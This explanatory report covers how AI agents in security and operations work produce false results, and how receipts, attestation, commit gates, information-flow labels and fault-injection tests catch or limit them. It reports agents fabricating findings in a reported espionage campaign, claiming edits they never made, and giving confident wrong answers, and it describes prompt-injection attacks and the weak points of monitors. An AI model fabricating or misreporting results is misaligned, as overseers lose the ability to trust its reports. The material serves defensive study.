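Attackers face the same problem with their own agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group it believed, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

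The attackers' system split each attack into smaller tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing passwords, and combined the results from many sessions. But Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. When results are combined, a password invented in one session could lead the next to try a login that doesn't exist. Anthropic considered such errors a significant barrier to automated attacks.

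The operators presumably wanted accurate results, but they received false ones without any of their targets needing to tamper with anything. Anthropic is the only source for this account. The Stack reports mounting criticism of it, including from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called such studies "dubious". The critics mainly disputed how much of the attack ran without people and whether the report helped defenders. Anthropic's claim that the agent invented findings is easier to believe, because it agrees with the tests of other agents described earlier.

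### The missing record of the AI's influence

After a break-in, investigators try to find out why nobody acted on the alert. The ticket may show that an analyst closed the alert at 2:10 p.m. with the note "no suspicious logins", but not that the analyst copied the note from an AI summary. The investigators could then conclude that the analyst had searched the log carelessly and recommend more training for analysts, when the error was in the summary.

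In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser argues that most enterprises' logs record what an employee did but rarely link it to the AI exchange that came before, if anyone kept that exchange at all. He cites OWASP's list of risks for agents, which warns that an agent can act as an "untraceable influence" on the person who carries out the final, recorded action. This is his expert judgement as a security executive, not the result of a survey of companies' logs.

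In the university study, Banstola and colleagues could identify the 35 word-for-word reports only because their system had kept the agent's drafts. On 26 tickets, the analyst had also deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain. Anyone who read only the ticket would see a firm conclusion under the analyst's name, with no sign that the agent had expressed doubt.

Without a record linking each AI-drafted summary to the analyst's decision, a security operations center (SOC) also can't calculate how often its analysts wrongly close an alert after reading one. Even if it counts missed attacks, it might not be able to tell the assistant's mistakes from the analysts' own.

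Rajhans recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before acting. That would help investigators, but opening an explanation does not prove that it changed the decision. A stronger record would include the analyst's view before and after seeing the AI's answer, but collecting it would add work to every alert.

### What assistants save

Analysts accept an assistant's reports partly because the assistant helps them. The three heaviest users of the university's agent estimated that it saved them 30% to 50% of their time on a ticket. One closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes with the agent, compared with an estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another had a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 or so by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes, longer than that analyst's estimate for a routine alert. The saving is uncertain because the analysts chose which tickets to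 give the agent, and nobody timed similar tickets without it.

Bono reports that analysts helped by an agent that made no mistakes found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working without it. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from accepting the agent's all-clears and closing those emails without anyone reading them.

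Bono supports automatically closing emails that the agent judges "not malicious", because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. But their review still seems to have value, since 54% of analysts in his data caught the false all-clear. With an agent that recognises 80% of malicious emails, analysts found about 70% of all malicious emails under automatic closing. Based on the error rates in the table, they would have found about 81% if they had reviewed every email and seen the agent's verdict.

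The agent's verdicts also prevent many false alarms. Suppose the agent calls 1,000 emails harmless and is right about 950 of them. At the rates in Bono's trial, analysts without AI would flag about 330 harmless emails and miss about 9 malicious ones. Analysts who saw the verdicts would flag about 130 and miss 23.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does. Bono's scoring gave analysts four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so trusting the agent would have raised their scores. The trade stops being worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, and an intruder who controls a server could easily do far more harm than that.

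## How can a reported result be checked against what ran?

An analyst with hundreds of alerts can't reopen the log behind every AI summary, but software can do part of that work. To check a claim about a command, the software needs evidence that the model could not have written, because a model that invents a log search can also invent a convincing transcript of it. Asking the model whether the search ran only produces more text from the model.

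*The AI agent said 'done'* describes coding agents that report editing a file they never changed, and offers hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI in response. One hook fingerprints the file before the edit and another does so afterwards. If the fingerprints match, the file has not changed, whatever the agent reports. In two days on one project, the hooks blocked five attempts to save code that failed its tests. The listed problems they caught don't include a falsely reported edit, so the trial doesn't show how often the fingerprints help.

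### How a receipt works

The fingerprint is a hash, a short, fixed-length string computed from data of any length. The commonly used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice the hash of a 120-line log identifies that exact log.

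Signing log records with a secret key prevents anyone without the key from forging them. A hash alone does not, because anyone who edits the log can compute a new hash. HMAC, a widely used method, uses the same key to create and check a signature. Ed25519 uses a private key to create the signature and a public key to check it, so an auditor can check records without being able to forge them.

A receipt combines the two. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system of this kind. For the administrator's log search, a receipt would work like this:

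1. The model requests the search. The harness runs it and records the tool, the arguments, the time and the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure.
2. The harness computes a hash of the arguments and a hash of the output, and gives the record an identifier.
3. The harness signs the record with a key that it keeps out of the prompt and out of reach of any tool the model can use.
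4. The model receives the output and the identifier, and cites the identifier beside each claim in its report.
5. A separate program looks up the cited receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with what the harness recorded.

In Basu's version, the signature is

*t* = HMAC-SHA256(*k*, *id* | *tool* | *h*<sub>in</sub> | *h*<sub>out</sub> | *time*)

where *k* is the secret key and *h*<sub>in</sub> and *h*<sub>out</sub> are the hashes of the input and output. Basu's receipts have no exit code, but they do include the number of results and some extracted facts, such as the senders of emails. According to the paper, changing the number of results invalidates the signature. The printed formula leaves that number out, however, so someone who could edit the stored receipts could change a 3 to a 0 and the signature would still pass. A recount would expose the change only if the harness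 had kept the full output. It is safer to sign every field that the checking program uses.

An exit code is useful but weak evidence, because some commands return the success code without doing their task, as the *RECEIPT* experiment showed.

If the agent never searched the log, the checking program finds no receipt. If the agent searched it but left the three outside logins out of its report, the recorded output contradicts the report, but this is harder for a program to detect. When an agent claims it found nothing, Basu's system checks that the tool returned zero results. This works if the command returned only outside logins. If it printed the whole log, the tool returned 120 results, and the program needs its own rule for identifying the suspicious lines.

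### How often receipt checks catch errors

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted replies in four languages. Six hundred were correct, and the other 1,200 contained planted errors, with 200 of each type.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
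| Inference presented as a fact from the tool | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies and took about 12 milliseconds per reply. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common and their rates average 87.2%. None of the six rates is a whole number of cases out of 200, so they may be averages over several runs. The rates are best read as approximate. Real fabrications may also be subtler than planted ones.

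The system missed 5.8% of invented calls, which is surprising because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. The likely weak point is the step before the lookup, where software works out which tool a sentence refers to. Models labelled their claims as instructed in only 85% to 92% of replies, depending on the model, and Basu treats unlabelled replies as unsupported.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a similar gap between checking records and checking prose. Maxwell's signing proxy runs outside the agent's process and passes messages between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy removes the signing key from the settings each server inherits, so a compromised server can't find the key there and sign its own receipts.

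The proxy distinguishes four outcomes: the tool completed the call, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed partway through. Only a completed call can support a claim of success. In Maxwell's tests, the proxy classified all 40 calls correctly, and the verification step rejected all 200 altered receipts.

A second component uses a small language model to find claims of completed actions in the agent's reply, then looks for a matching receipt. It correctly classified 93.2% of 250 prepared replies, with a median delay of 17.9 milliseconds. On 60 replies from agents that used tools through the proxy, it caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 acceptable replies, for an accuracy of 76.7%. A general 12-billion-parameter model used as a judge scored 80.0% on the same replies, but the difference could be due to chance.

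Seven of the 13 false alarms were replies of the form "attempted X, but failed". Maxwell allows a high rate of false alarms because each leads to only one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. But an agent that has to rewrite an honest report of failure might replace it with something worse.

The component also lets through any reply in which the agent doesn't claim to have changed anything outside the conversation. "No suspicious logins" describes the result of a search, so it would probably pass without a receipt. The proxy also records only what goes through it. If an agent can run shell commands directly, as coding agents usually can, the harness that runs those commands would have to sign them too.

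### Tying a claim to its receipt

A genuine receipt can accompany the wrong claim. An agent might cite Monday's log search in its report on Tuesday's logins, and the signature would still be valid. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by computing one hash over the claim, its evidence and the run that produced it. Apart from a fixed label at the start, the hash is

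*D* = SHA-256(*D*<sub>exec</sub> ∥ *h*<sub>c</sub> ∥ *ρ* ∥ *H*<sub>R</sub> ∥ *H*<sub>m</sub>)

The symbol ∥ means the parts are joined end to end. *D*<sub>exec</sub> is a hash of every step up to the answer, in order, and *h*<sub>c</sub> is a hash of the claim's exact words. *ρ* is the claim's position in the answer, *H*<sub>R</sub> covers the passages cited as evidence, and *H*<sub>m</sub> identifies the run and its collection of sources. Moving Monday's evidence into Tuesday's report changes at least one part, so the hash no longer matches.

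Researchers swapped claims, evidence, runs or source versions 1,280 times, and a joint hash check detected 1,275 of the swaps. It wrongly rejected 0.31% of genuine records and took 0.47 milliseconds per record. The joint hash caught 99.2% of swapped claims, while a citation with a separate activity log caught 18.0%, or 22.7% when both had the same run number.

The joint hash uses no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the whole record could compute a matching hash. Hu and colleagues therefore assume that the program recording the run is trustworthy. If an intruder might reach the record, the record also needs a signature or a copy of its hash stored elsewhere.

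Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim is a separate problem. The researchers' simplest test accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. By that rule, a log entry reading "outside login accepted" supports the claim "outside login blocked", since two of the claim's three words match. The rule accepted all 16 misleading claims in one trial. A stricter checker that looks for conflicts still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in an independently labelled set, and 9.4% when the errors were of types new to it.

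### Proving which program ran

A receipt is only as trustworthy as the harness that signs it. If another company runs the agent, a customer may want proof that the company is using the published harness and not one that signs any result it is given. Hardware attestation can provide this proof. Some processors and cloud services can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a statement about what ran there.

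*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. When the program loads, the platform hashes the program's code. After the program answers, the platform signs a statement containing that hash and a hash of the input and answer. The user checks the signature with the platform's public certificate, computes the expected hash from the published code, and checks that both this hash and the hash of the input and answer match the statement.

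The researchers used this to prove that an agent's safety filter had run. They changed the filter's code in ten trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in 100, and the check detected every change. On Amazon's isolated hardware, generating answers and running the filters took 25% to 38% longer, and each signed statement added about 98 milliseconds. The larger machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for the very small machine used as a comparison. An organisation that already rents large machines would face a smaller increase.

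Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as evidence of safety. One filter they used recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and a valid proof shows only that the filter ran. The developer's agent is also outside the measured code. If it can run arbitrary commands in the isolated area, it might get around the filter. A harness that offers a shell there would face the same risk.

Attestation is also hard to obtain for the model itself. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that most services that sell access to language models lack the required hardware. It adds that an attested agent can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing.

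An attacker who can't forge a record might replace the log with an older copy, in which every entry is valid but the latest ones are missing. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a platform that adds a number from a protected counter to each entry. The counter only goes up. If the log ends at entry 900 and the counter stands at 950, the platform can detect that the log is out of date.

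These methods prove different things:

| Successful check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The data is the same as when someone computed the hash | Who produced it |
| Valid receipt | The holder of the key recorded these bytes as the result of this call | Whether the bytes are true or complete, and whether the summary is faithful |
| Claim tied to a receipt | The claim belongs to this run and cites this passage | Whether the passage supports the claim |
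| Valid attestation | A known program ran on protected hardware and gave this answer | Whether the program works well and its inputs were true |

If the call returns only the first 50 lines of the log, the harness signs a valid receipt for 50 lines. If the intruder has deleted the three logins, it signs a valid receipt for 117 lines. Both receipts are accurate because the call did return those bytes. Maxwell acknowledges that a malicious server's false response would likewise receive a valid signature. Basu found that claims with the highest trust rating were correct 98.7% of the time, and that most of the remaining errors came from wrong data in the tool itself.

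### Checking the answer with code

Another approach is to check whether the agent's answer follows from its tool results. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents often give confident wrong answers after a tool fault, and built a Monitor to catch such answers. Once an error appears in a run, a second language model reviews each later step and can advise the agent. The Monitor also runs a series of checks on the agent's final answer to determine whether to accept it.

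In an early version, the second model simply judged whether the final answer was invented. It rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. The other 33 presumably reported a failure or stated no result. The model was therefore about as likely to reject a good answer as a bad one, because it was judging correctness without a way to verify it. Code can't judge a whole answer either, but it can establish whether a number appears in a database result. The researchers replaced the single judgement with four checks:

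1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool results. It rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
2. **Surface.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. **Recompute.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it again from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
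4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked.

The recalculation happens before the grounding check can reject anything. Otherwise, the Monitor would reject correct totals that the agent calculated itself, since these may not appear in any tool result. The grounding check is also lenient, because an answer with one real value and one invented value passes.

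After a rejection, the agent gets advice and one chance to revise its answer, so a correct answer rejected by mistake is not necessarily lost. The table shows the results for all runs that were assigned a fault.

| Outcome | No Monitor | Full Monitor | Monitor without the drift check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Wrong answer stated as fact | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Failure reported, or no result stated | 37.1% | 33.0% | 31.9% |

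The two Llama agents' success rates rose most, from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. DeepSeek-V4's rose from 68% to 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of wrong answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Some of the drop in correct answers may come from the recalculation, which misread tasks that required a derived value, such as a converted total, and rejected some correct answers.

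The Monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. The step-by-step review uses most of those calls, and the final checks need at most one. The reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also stronger than any of the agents, so part of the gain may come from its advice and not from the checks. The version without the drift check seems to have kept the reviewer, so the results don't separate the effect of the advice from that of the checks. An instruction to be honest, which needs no extra calls, achieved more than half of the full Monitor's reduction in wrong answers but did not make the agents more successful.

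The Monitor helped least with partial data, the most harmful fault in the study. The full Monitor reduced wrong answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. When the Monitor ran without its drift check, the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no Monitor. The Monitor did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because it begins its review only after an error and a shortened result looks like a success.

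### A wrong total that the recalculation confirms

In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the correct figure was $48,750. The tool had returned half of the rows, and the agent had added them up correctly. Kaynar and colleagues do not print the rows, but suppose that the table has eight sales and these four came back:

$9,500 + $8,250 + $7,750 + $6,500 = $32,000

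The recalculation adds the same four numbers and confirms the $32,000 total. The drift check also passes, because the agent did answer the question about total revenue. A receipt would be valid too, since the tool did return those four rows. None of these checks reads the rows that contain the missing $16,750.

A separate query for the number of rows would expose the error. It would return 8, but the agent received only 4 rows. Software should accept the total only when the two numbers match. The fault would not affect the count, because it drops rows and the count is a single value. Repeating the original query would not have helped, because the fault was permanent and shortened the result each time.

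The software should take the count and the rows from the same database snapshot, since a sale recorded between the two queries would cause a false alarm. It could also have the database calculate the total, $48,750, for the agent to compare with its own figure.

A line count would expose the shortened login log in the same way, because the agent has 50 lines and the server has 120. It would not expose the intruder's deletions, because the server and the agent would both have 117 lines. Matching counts also don't show that the values are right, since an attacker could change an address without removing the line.

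### Inspecting the machine afterwards

When an agent claims to have changed something, software can check directly whether the change was made. For example, if the administrator's agent reports that it has blocked the outside address, a program can check the firewall's current rules for the block.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested this for actions with an uncertain outcome. A request may time out after the server has carried it out, and an agent that tries again then does the same thing twice. Their wrapper around the tools checks a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the system if the action worked. With *S*′ as the state after the action, the condition for recording an invoice is

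*C*(*S*′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is correct] ∧ [its amount is correct]

All three parts must hold, because a check that only looked for the row would accept an invoice with the wrong amount. Some systems take a moment to show a change, so the check can also return "unknown", in which case the wrapper waits and looks again.

The test used Gemini Flash-Lite, simulated tools and two tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. On the task of activating a customer's account, at the highest fault level, agents without the wrapper succeeded in 64% of runs and repeated an action in 72%. With the wrapper, they succeeded in 100% and repeated an action in 20%. The task required exactly one welcome message, so it is puzzling that every run succeeded when some repeated an action, unless the repeats involved other steps or the measure of success ignored them.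 In a separate run on the same task, checking alone did at least as well as checking followed by a retry, with success rates of about 80% and 72%.

An agent can also make changes that nobody asked for. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate older desktop software, checks for this by comparing files and databases before and after each run. For a task that edits a patient's record, its validator accepts only the intended change. The agent's own report of success does not affect the verdict. If the agent reports success but returns the wrong patient's identifier, the benchmark counts the run as an invalid success.

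Writing a validator for every task takes work, so *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tries a general one. When the agent declares a task finished, a fresh language model inspects the machine. It reads the user's instructions and the saved files but not the agent's messages or plan, so a persuasive report can't influence it. In one case, the agent had imported a calendar, and a file in the downloads folder held all 14 events. The checker opened the calendar's own storage, found only eight, and sent the agent back to work.

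Without the checker, the share of fully completed tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%. But the checker accepted 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it. Yang and colleagues attribute most of these misses to wrong values, not to missing or unsaved work. The checker found output that was missing or in the wrong place. But although it didn't see the agent's report, it read the same sources as the agent, interpreted them the same way and reached the same wrong answer.

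State checks help little with the administrator's original question, because a log search leaves no changed state to check. An intruder who controls the server could also falsify what the checking program reads there. A check from another machine, such as an attempt to connect from the blocked address, would be harder to fake than a list of rules printed by the server.

### Comparing with a second source

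If data was false before the agent read it, the error can be caught only by checking the facts against another source. Basu's system does this for agents whose tool calls it can't record. It opens the web pages the agent cites, repeats calculations and checks important claims against another source, such as a second provider of share prices. These checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds, far more than looking up a receipt, and can fail if a page has changed or blocks the request.

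In the login example, the second source could be the SIEM, if the server sends it each log entry as it is written. Entries that arrived before the intruder gained control remain in the SIEM after the intruder edits the file on the server. Comparing the two logs reveals the three missing lines and their contents. The network's firewall, which runs different software on a different machine, may also have recorded the three connections.

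A second source adds less the more causes of error it shares with the first. Suppose each of two sources is wrong about a given day one time in 20. If their errors are independent, both are wrong one time in 400 (1/20 × 1/20). But if the same forwarding program supplies both, and that program fails one time in 50, both are wrong at least one time in 50, or eight times as often. If two AI agents search the same edited log, their agreement adds almost nothing, because both rely on the same altered record.

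The comparison should also run outside the agent, in ordinary software that reads both sources directly. If the agent fetches the second log and reports that it matches the first, the analyst still has to verify that report. A mismatch gives the analyst three specific lines to investigate before closing the alert, but it doesn't establish which source is wrong, because a forwarding program can send an entry twice or lose one.

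## How can a system be built and tested so that a false result does little harm?

Comparing two logs exposes an intruder's deletions only if the intruder had no access to the second log. Sometimes both logs will be wrong, and the agent will then work from a false record that passes every check. A safe design therefore also limits what the agent can do, so that acting on a false record causes little harm.

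So far, the administrator's agent has only written reports. Suppose it can also manage the firewall, and the administrator blocked the outside address as a precaution when the alert came in. The agent reads the edited log, finds no login from that address and removes the block, so one false result lets the intruder back in.

### Separating proposals from changes

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, surveyed research on agents that run networks and cloud services. They recommend a propose-commit split. The model may gather evidence and draft a change, but it cannot carry the change out. A separate program, the gate, decides whether to apply the draft, and the model has no way around it. They define the gate for a proposed change *a* as

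*g*(*a*, *E*, Π) = 1 if Π(*a*) = 1 and *I*(*x* ⊕ *a*) = 1 and Integrity(*E*) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The gate applies the change only if *g* is 1. Π is the organisation's policy on who may change what. *x* is the system's current state, *x* ⊕ *a* is its state after the change, and *I* tests whether the new state has the properties the organisation requires. *E* is the evidence the agent collected, and the last test checks where it came from and whether its parts agree.

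For the firewall, the organisation might require that no unapproved outside address can reach the server's login service. The gate would reject removing the block, whatever the log contains, because this test does not use the agent's evidence. If the rule instead lifted any block after a day without logins, the gate would rely on the edited log and approve the change. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that a gate is only as good as its policy and tests.

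*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes that the model choose from a fixed list of action types and that ordinary software make the decision, so that persuasive text cannot affect that decision. This protects the rule the software uses, but an attacker may still be able to falsify the facts it applies the rule to.

Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* explains that the design also includes human approval for high-impact changes and a staged rollout that operators can reverse. An operator might apply a new firewall rule to one server first and have the system restore the old rule automatically if suspicious traffic appears. The rollback cannot undo the copying of any data that an intruder took in the meantime.

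Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that make changes. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report one of the few direct tests of gates. They simulated 2,880 situations in which an agent proposed an action, such as restarting a job or changing access rights, often based on outdated data. Each proposal then went through two checks by language models, and the gate approved the action only if it passed both. The table shows how many of 849 unsafe proposals got through.

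| Models doing the checks | Both checks used data from the agent's own source | One check used an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| The same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped far more than changing the model. But when every source was out of date, two different models with an independent source still approved 41.4% of the unsafe proposals. The advantage of independence disappeared in a separate test on financial questions, where the checking models were too weak to judge the answers. All the models were small and the faults were accidental, so the percentages do not apply to attacks on larger systems.

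A correct check can also go out of date before the action happens. In 36 trials on a real database, Zheng and colleagues had another program change the data just after the gate's last check. Every gate that relied only on models' earlier checks let through the same 12 unsafe actions. A gate that tested all the conditions in the same database transaction as the action let none through, because nothing could come between the test and the action.

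### When a person has to approve

Human approval is a weak safeguard if people approve out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* argues that human approval helps only if an automatic check screens requests first, because reviewers tire and an attacker can flood them with requests. It also proposes a fixed limit on requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to keep the number low, in which software always blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

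### Labels that follow the data

A gate can make better decisions if it knows which data influenced a proposal. In an information-flow design, software labels each piece of data by its origin and passes the label on to everything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system at Microsoft and called it FIDES. One of its labels marks data as trusted (**T**) or untrusted (**U**), and anything that combines the two becomes untrusted:

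**T** ⊔ **U** = **U**

A second label lists who may read the data, so the software can stop an agent from sending a private file to the wrong person.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the top three emails in a mailbox and send the summary to someone on Slack, a messaging service. An ordinary agent reads the emails, which makes its whole prompt untrusted. A strict policy must then block the Slack message, because an outsider's email could have prompted it. FIDES handles the request as follows:

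1. The main model has seen only the user's request, which is trusted. It asks for the three emails.
2. FIDES stores the text of the emails outside the prompt and gives the main model a placeholder for it, so the prompt stays trusted.
3. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored text. FIDES labels the summary untrusted and stores it behind another placeholder.
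4. The main model requests a Slack message to the person the user named, with the second placeholder as its text.
5. FIDES checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient came from trusted data. Both did, so it inserts the summary and sends the message.

If an email contains an order to forward the mailbox to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. But Costa and colleagues point out that an email could still make the second model write an empty summary, which FIDES would deliver. If the stored text were a server log, the empty summary would falsely indicate that there were no problems. A policy could require the message text to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send a summary of mail from outsiders.

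The labels record where data came from, not whether it is true. A user name typed by a stranger is labeled untrusted even if it is accurate. The timestamp a server adds to a log entry might be labeled trusted, and it would keep that label even after an intruder took over the server and edited the file.

FIDES can also show the main model a restricted answer drawn from untrusted text, such as yes or no, because a single yes or no can hardly carry an instruction. The answer can still be false, and an attacker could hide an intrusion by causing a false "no" to the question of whether anyone logged in from outside.

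### What labels stop and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and 0 times with them on.

The zero comes from a recount by hand, in which the researchers decided that none of the three successes AgentDojo's own scoring had recorded against the full system was real. Across all the agents, they excluded, among other cases, attacks that altered text without changing what the agent did. Those attacks are the most like a false all-clear, so the zero is strong evidence about forbidden actions but little evidence about false reports.

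The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, and FIDES completed 50%. Many of the failures are intended. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so part of the drop in completed tasks should shrink as models improve.

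The choice of policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a different policy based on where the data came from.

Counting every blocked action as a failure overstates how much a defense hinders an agent if a person is available to approve the action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues therefore counted the approvals an agent needed. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

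Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals, but a mistaken endorsement would also cover all ten. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve the requests in successful runs, so they did not measure how well people judge them.

### Rules for closing alerts

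A SOC assistant that can close an alert can end an investigation, so closing an alert should go through the same gate as changing the firewall, even if the assistant can otherwise only read logs. Four rules would limit the damage from a false result.

**An assistant should not be able to close a serious alert on the evidence of one source.** Zheng and colleagues found that a second opinion based on the same faulty data stopped few bad decisions. For an alert about an outside login, the system could require both the server's log and the firewall's record. The detection rule or the importance of the machine should determine which alerts are serious. If the assistant made that judgement, a false result could lower the alert's rating and then justify closing it.

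Tsegai and colleagues reduced missed attacks with an improved design, AIDA, that requires more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another, with a separate context, challenges that verdict. A third weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence, applies the stricter standard for closing, and can order further searches. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, far fewer than the five ordinary designs described earlier.

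Reviewing verdicts in a separate context seems to matter. When one of the ordinary designs reviewed its own verdicts, it corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. AIDA's final agent corrected 31 errors and reversed no correct verdict. However, the researchers tested AIDA on the same alerts they had used to find the failures that guided its design, so it may do worse on others. All its agents also search the same SIEM, so agreement among them would not count as confirmation from a second source.

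**The raw evidence must appear beside the summary.** An analyst can then check a sentence such as "no suspicious logins" against the log lines next to it. Ordinary software should select those lines with a fixed search, because a model that left the three logins out of its summary could also leave them out of its evidence. Bilal and colleagues add that less experienced operators may be worse at spotting plausible errors, while long explanations slow down experienced ones. Showing the evidence exposes careless summaries and many planted instructions, but not log lines that an intruder has deleted.

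**An aborted or incomplete analysis counts as unresolved.** Otherwise, malware that makes the assistant give up would be treated as benign. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar rule to control the release of scientific results. A reviewing model answers "approve", "reject" or "uncertain", and any answer except "approve" blocks release in that round. An attacker could exploit such a rule by overwhelming the analysts with hundreds of failed analyses. Bilal and colleagues list this kind of jamming as a threat and recommend falling back to a simpler procedure when it happens. A SOC could also group failures with the same origin into one case.

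**A system can allow the answer "could not determine".** Sethi and colleagues found that a model gives far fewer dishonest replies when it can report a failed retrieval. The risk is that an assistant will use this answer to avoid every hard case. *Structure Before Intelligence* reports a version of this problem and describes changing the instructions so that a missing optional check is no longer a reason to answer "uncertain".

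Bilal and colleagues suggest a score that penalises both mistakes. In their made-up example, an agent investigates 100 incidents, 50 with enough evidence for a diagnosis and 50 from which the tester has removed something essential. It stops or escalates in 42 of the incomplete cases and 6 of the complete ones:

42/50 − 6/50 = 0.72

An agent that always declined to answer would score 50/50 − 50/50 = 0, and so would one that never declined.

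### Testing with planted results

Ordinary software tests can miss these failures because they often check only whether the agent called the right tool with valid arguments, according to Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Synthetic Tool-Return Fault Injection for AI Agents* (2026). It recommends placing a small program between the agent and its tools to replace good results with false ones in the correct format, such as an order whose delivery date is before its order date.

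For the login question, a tester could build a log with three outside logins and plant one fault at a time:

| Test | What the agent receives | Outcome that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rows | 50 lines, although a separate count gives 120 | The agent gets the rest and finds the logins, or the alert stays open |
| False error | An error message, although the log is readable | The agent tries again or uses another source, or answers "could not determine" |
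| Contradictory values | 117 lines from the server and 120 from the SIEM | The agent reports the conflict, and the alert stays open |
| No fault, three outside logins | All 120 lines from both sources | The agent reports all three logins |
| No fault, no outside logins | A complete log of 117 lines from both sources | The agent closes the alert |

The last test matters because an assistant that escalates everything would pass the other four.

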